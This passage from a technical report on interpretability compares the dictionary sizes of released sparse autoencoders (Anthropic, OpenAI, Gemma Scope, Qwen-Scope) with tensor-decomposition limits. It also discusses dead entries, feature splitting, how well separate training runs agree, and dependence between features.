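At $n=64$, a generic symmetric tensor determines at most 714 components, because the limit is about $n^2/6$ rather than $n^2=4096$. Failure above 714 is therefore not evidence of computational difficulty, and only ranks from $n^{3/2}=512$ to 714 are informative for tensor methods. Below $n=30$, the uniqueness limit is lower than $n^{3/2}$, so there is no gap to test.

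| $n$ | $n^{3/2}$ | Most components determined | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 714 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 4096 | 11,050 | 2.7 |
| 1024 | 32,768 | 175,274 | 5.3 |
| 4096 | 262,144 | 2,798,250 | 10.7 |

Success at small $n$ can also be misleading, because brute force is feasible there. By the estimate that power iteration needs a starting overlap of about $\sqrt{3r}/n$ to reach a component, roughly one random start in 60,000 should succeed at $n=64$ and $r=512$, and a single processor could run that many in minutes. At $n=256$ and $r=4096$, the figure is about one in a billion. An experiment therefore has to limit the number of operations to a fixed power of $n$, or report how the work grows with $n$.

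Measuring the exponent is harder than detecting a failure. If the failure rank grew like $n^2/(\log n)^2$, it would look like a power law with exponent 1.6 between $n=64$ and $n=512$, which is difficult to tell from 1.5. Such data also could not contradict Wein's theorem, because the theorem's constants are such that it rules out nothing at these sizes.

For a layer of 4096 neurons, the failure rank at that width matters more than the exponent in the limit of large $n$. An exact tensor with $n=1024$ takes about 4 gigabytes in single precision, so experiments could track the failure rank up to that size. Estimating it at $n=4096$ would require extrapolating over two more doublings of $n$.

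## Dictionary sizes of released sparse autoencoders

Interpretability teams have trained sparse autoencoders on large language models with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries, about 2000 times the number of planted features in SynthSAEBench. The developers publish these sizes and usually the activation width, so we can compare the sizes with $n^{3/2}$ and $n^2$.

### Training on samples

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into $m$ latents $f_1(x),\dots,f_m(x)$. Each is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$ followed by a cut-off that sets most latents to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

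$$\hat x=b+\sum_{j=1}^{m}f_j(x)\,d_j .$$

The vectors $d_j$ are the entries of the dictionary, $m$ is its size and $b$ is a constant offset. Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent on batches of a few thousand activations to reduce the average squared error $|x-\hat x|^2$. To keep the latents sparse, some designs penalize the size or number of active latents, while TopK keeps only the $k$ largest.

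This procedure minimizes reconstruction error on the samples, without forming a moment tensor. Because of the cut-off, this error depends on more than the moments of any fixed order. A dictionary with more than $n^{3/2}$ entries would therefore not contradict Wein's theorem, even if every entry were a true feature. The ratio of $m$ to $n^{3/2}$ only shows how far the number of directions developers look for exceeds the limit of fast third-moment methods.

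### Sizes and thresholds

Anthropic trained the largest dictionaries in the table. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small and GPT-4 for *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, first released in June 2024).

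The other suites cover open models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 400 autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), announced on 19 December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), covers Gemma 3. Llama Scope covers Llama-3.1-8B, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models. The table gives the largest dictionary for each model listed, except that it omits a test run with about 2 million entries on GPT-2 small.

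| Reported by | Date | Model | Width $n$ | Dictionary $m$ | $m/n$ | $m/n^{3/2}$ | $m/n^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | never published | 33,554,432 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | GPT-4 | never published | 16 million | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | GPT-2 small | 768 | 131,072 | 171 | 6.2 | 0.22 |
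| Lieberum and colleagues | Aug 2024 | Gemma 2 2B | 2304 | 1,048,576 | 455 | 9.5 | 0.20 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Aug 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | 3584 | 1,048,576 | 293 | 4.9 | 0.08 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Aug 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 4608 | 131,072 | 28 | 0.42 | 0.006 |
| Llama Scope | Oct 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 4096 | 131,072 | 32 | 0.50 | 0.008 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Dec 2025 | Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 1,048,576 | 1638 | 65 | 2.6 |
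| McDougall and colleagues | Dec 2025 | Gemma 3 1B | 1152 | 1,048,576 | 910 | 27 | 0.79 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Dec 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | 5376 | 1,048,576 | 195 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | May 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2048 | 131,072 | 64 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | May 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | 5120 | 81,920 | 16 | 0.22 | 0.003 |

Gemma 2 2B has width $n=2304=48^2$, so $n^{3/2}=48^3=110{,}592$ and $n^2=5{,}308{,}416$. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries with $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ entries on three of the model's 26 layers. That is 455 entries per dimension, 9.5 times $n^{3/2}$ and a fifth of $n^2$. It also exceeds $(n+1)(n+2)/6\approx 885{,}888$, the maximum number of generic directions that a third-order tensor of this width determines. The dictionaries for GPT-2 small, Gemma 3 270M and Gemma 3 1B also exceed the limits for their widths.

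Each of these Gemma 2 dictionaries was trained on 16 billion activations. With 50 entries active for each one, an average entry would fire about 760,000 times, so a lack of data is unlikely to prevent recovery of a typical feature.

The widths $n$ of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are unpublished, so the ratio of dictionary size to $n^{3/2}$ is unknown for both models, but it is almost certainly above 1. GPT-4's dictionary of 16 million entries would be smaller than $n^{3/2}$ only if $n$ were more than about 64,000, and Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary of 34 million only if $n$ were more than about 104,000. For comparison, GPT-3 had a width of 12,288.

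The trainer also chooses how many entries are active at once. *Qwen-Scope* offers 50 and 100, and Gemma Scope 2 has targets between 10 and 150. For the model widths $n$ in these two suites, $\sqrt n$ lies between 25 and 73. Many of these dictionaries therefore have about as many active entries as the sample-based theorems without a cap on $r$ allow, or more.

### Entries are not features

A dictionary's size is a training setting. Shi and colleagues distinguish it from the number of features, which nobody knows. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of seven sizes, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 entries. The ratio of dictionary size to $n^{3/2}$ therefore runs from 0.15 to 9.5 for the same activations. McDougall and colleagues' largest dictionaries for Gemma 3 270M and Gemma 3 27B are the same size, although the models' activation widths differ by a factor of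 eight.

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, so it does not show when to stop adding entries. In the extreme case they describe, an infinitely wide dictionary could contain an entry for every direction and reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active latent, without revealing any structure. Templeton and colleagues chose the training length for their largest dictionary by minimizing the loss for a fixed computing budget, a criterion that also has no connection to the number of features.

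Some dictionary entries stop firing during training. Templeton and colleagues called an entry dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. By this definition, about 2% of the smallest Claude dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. Going from 4 million to 34 million entries therefore raised the number of live entries only from about 2.7 million to about 11.7 million.

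Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of entries were dead without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and training dead entries to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. A live entry need not be a true feature, though, and an entry for a true feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually be counted as dead.

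Larger dictionaries often replace one general entry with several specialized ones, and the sparsity penalty can encourage this. Suppose the true features are ten colours and ten shapes, and every activation contains one of each. A dictionary of 20 entries needs two active entries per activation. A dictionary of 100 entries, one for each coloured shape, reconstructs the activations equally well with only one active entry, but it has five times as many entries as there are features.

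Lieberum and colleagues consider it plausible that wide dictionaries learn such combinations, but they do not measure what share of the learned features are combinations. In their Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, features typically fire less often as dictionary size grows. Feature splitting would cause this, but so would finding rarer features.

The Gemma Scope suite contains more than 30 million entries in total, many of which probably overlap, according to Lieberum and colleagues. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured one kind of redundancy within single dictionaries. In the middle layers of ten language models, a few tokens produce enormous values in a few coordinates, so one direction carries between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. A single entry could represent this direction, but each dictionary contained between 38 and 106 entries that point partly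 along it and rebuild it together. They make up about 1% of the live entries. The total share of duplicates could be much higher, since this count covers only one direction.

Other evidence suggests that the dictionaries miss features. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The Claude dictionaries leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The number of features could therefore be larger or smaller than the dictionary size.

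High explained variance can also hide large errors. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

### Agreement between training runs

Without knowing the true features, one can train two autoencoders from different random starting weights and compare their dictionary entries. Chance cannot explain a match, because two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with probability below $10^{-100}$.

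Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the entries of two TopK dictionaries one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two dictionaries of 131,072 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their entries, and two of 32,768 entries for the smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a dictionary appeared in no other run. Many of the unshared entries had clear interpretations, so each run probably missed some features.

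The overlap between two training runs does not provide a reliable estimate of the number of true features, $r$. If each run picked $m$ features at random from the $r$ true ones, two runs would share a fraction $m/r$. For Llama 3 8B, where the shared fraction is 0.3, this gives $r=131{,}072/0.3\approx437{,}000$, or 1.7 times $n^{3/2}$. But the same model predicts that larger dictionaries agree more, and Paulo and Belrose found that they agree less. Perhaps small dictionaries all find the same frequent features, while large ones differ in which rare features they add. Agreement would also fall if large dictionaries split features in different ways.

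*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison of 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 entries, for one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the entries were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Longer training, on 10 billion tokens, reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

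| Study | Model | Dictionary $m$ | $m/n^{3/2}$ | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 0.50 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 0.77 | 75% on average |
| Delisle and Tan | ten models | $4n$ | 0.04–0.18 | 44–68% |

The criteria differ because only Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to match. In their two rows, the dictionary larger than $n^{3/2}$ has the higher agreement, but the models also differ. The table shows no visible break at $n^{3/2}$, and it has no agreement figures for dictionaries five or ten times that size. Gemma Scope cannot fill this gap, because Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that Google used the same seed for every autoencoder in the suite. Gemma Scope 2 includes some dictionaries trained with different seeds.

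The training objective strongly affects stability. With the older penalty on the sum of the latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found 81% of entries stable and 0.3% unstable, but the dictionary explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Both objectives used the same activations, so part of the disagreement under TopK comes from the method and not from missing information in the data.

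Some of it also comes from how the features are arranged. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a common plane, and activated 8 at a time. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed roughly on where the plane was. This happened with fewer than $n^{3/2}=181$ features, so crowding in a plane was enough to prevent recovery.

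Agreement between runs also varies across entries. Delisle and Tan ranked entries by how much removing each one worsens the language model's predictions. In five models, runs shared only 5–11% of the top 50 entries, compared with 47–63% of all entries. The cause was the dominant direction, which each run rebuilt from a different set of entries. Training on activations without that direction raised agreement on the top 50 to 73–99.5%, while agreement over the whole dictionary stayed at 44–68%. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable entries matter most for reconstruction and prediction. The two results can both hold if important entries agree less only at the very top of the ranking. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and agreement over all entries, which is consistent with this.

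High agreement would still not prove recovery. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so two matching entries could each be more than 20 degrees from the true direction. Runs could also share a mistake, such as learning the same combination of colour and shape. The measure does rule out one kind of failure. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the stable share collapsed, while automated interpretability ratings could remain high.

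### Learned directions compared with random ones

The $n^{3/2}$ results assume random directions. If a layer had 262,144 independent features of equal strength along random directions in 4096 dimensions, its variance would be nearly the same in every direction, and no direction would have more than about 0.03% of the total. Delisle and Tan measured at least 70% along one direction. In some models, much of this comes from the first token of a text. Excluding that token lowers the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Unequal feature strengths could explain part of the remaining excess, but the activations do not fit the simple random model.

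The dictionary entries are not spread like random directions either. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.04 with any fixed one. The roughly 65 GPT-2 entries that rebuild the dominant direction each have an overlap of at least 0.1 with it. If all 65 had an overlap of 0.25 with the same sign, they would add $65\times0.25^3\approx1$ to the cubic form along that direction. This is about the value at a true component of weight 1, so it could mislead algorithms that look for peaks.

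Gerasimov and colleagues found that the effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors uses, was about 80% of $n$ for the stable entries and 59–65% for the unstable ones. Part of this difference is probably because there are more stable entries (roughly 8550) than unstable ones (roughly 1600). By one common definition, the effective rank would be 92% of $n$ for 8550 random directions in 768 dimensions and 68% for 1600.

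A simple classifier given only an entry's direction predicts whether the entry is unstable with an F1 score of about 0.7, and it works nearly as well on dictionaries from other runs. This is stronger evidence of structure, because the classifier could not do better than chance if the directions were random.

### Dependence between entries

The formula for the third cumulant tensor also assumes that features fire independently, but several entries in real dictionaries clearly do not. Gao and colleagues found that the same two entries fired most often in every GPT-2 small dictionary they examined. One is active on about 40% of tokens and fires more towards the end of the context. The other is active on about 35% and fires more towards the beginning. Both depend on position, so they cannot be independent of each other.

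Even a weak dependence between such frequent entries matters at third order. For two on-off features that fire with probabilities 0.4 and 0.35 and have a correlation of $-0.1$, the mixed terms in the tensor have weights of about $-0.007$ and $-0.005$, which are larger in magnitude than the 0.001 weight of a feature that fires on one token in a thousand.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the 62 entries that rebuild the dominant direction fire almost exclusively on the first token, so they occur together far more often than independent entries would. Delisle and Tan also found evidence that such entries depend on one another to be useful. In four models, removing only the part of an important entry that lies outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole entry, apparently because other active entries normally cancel that part.

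These dependencies may reflect training more than the language model. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on entries that fire often, which eliminated every entry that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Both of GPT-2's position entries would be in that group. The model still needs to represent position, so a dictionary trained with this penalty has to spread that information over entries that fire less often or leave it out.
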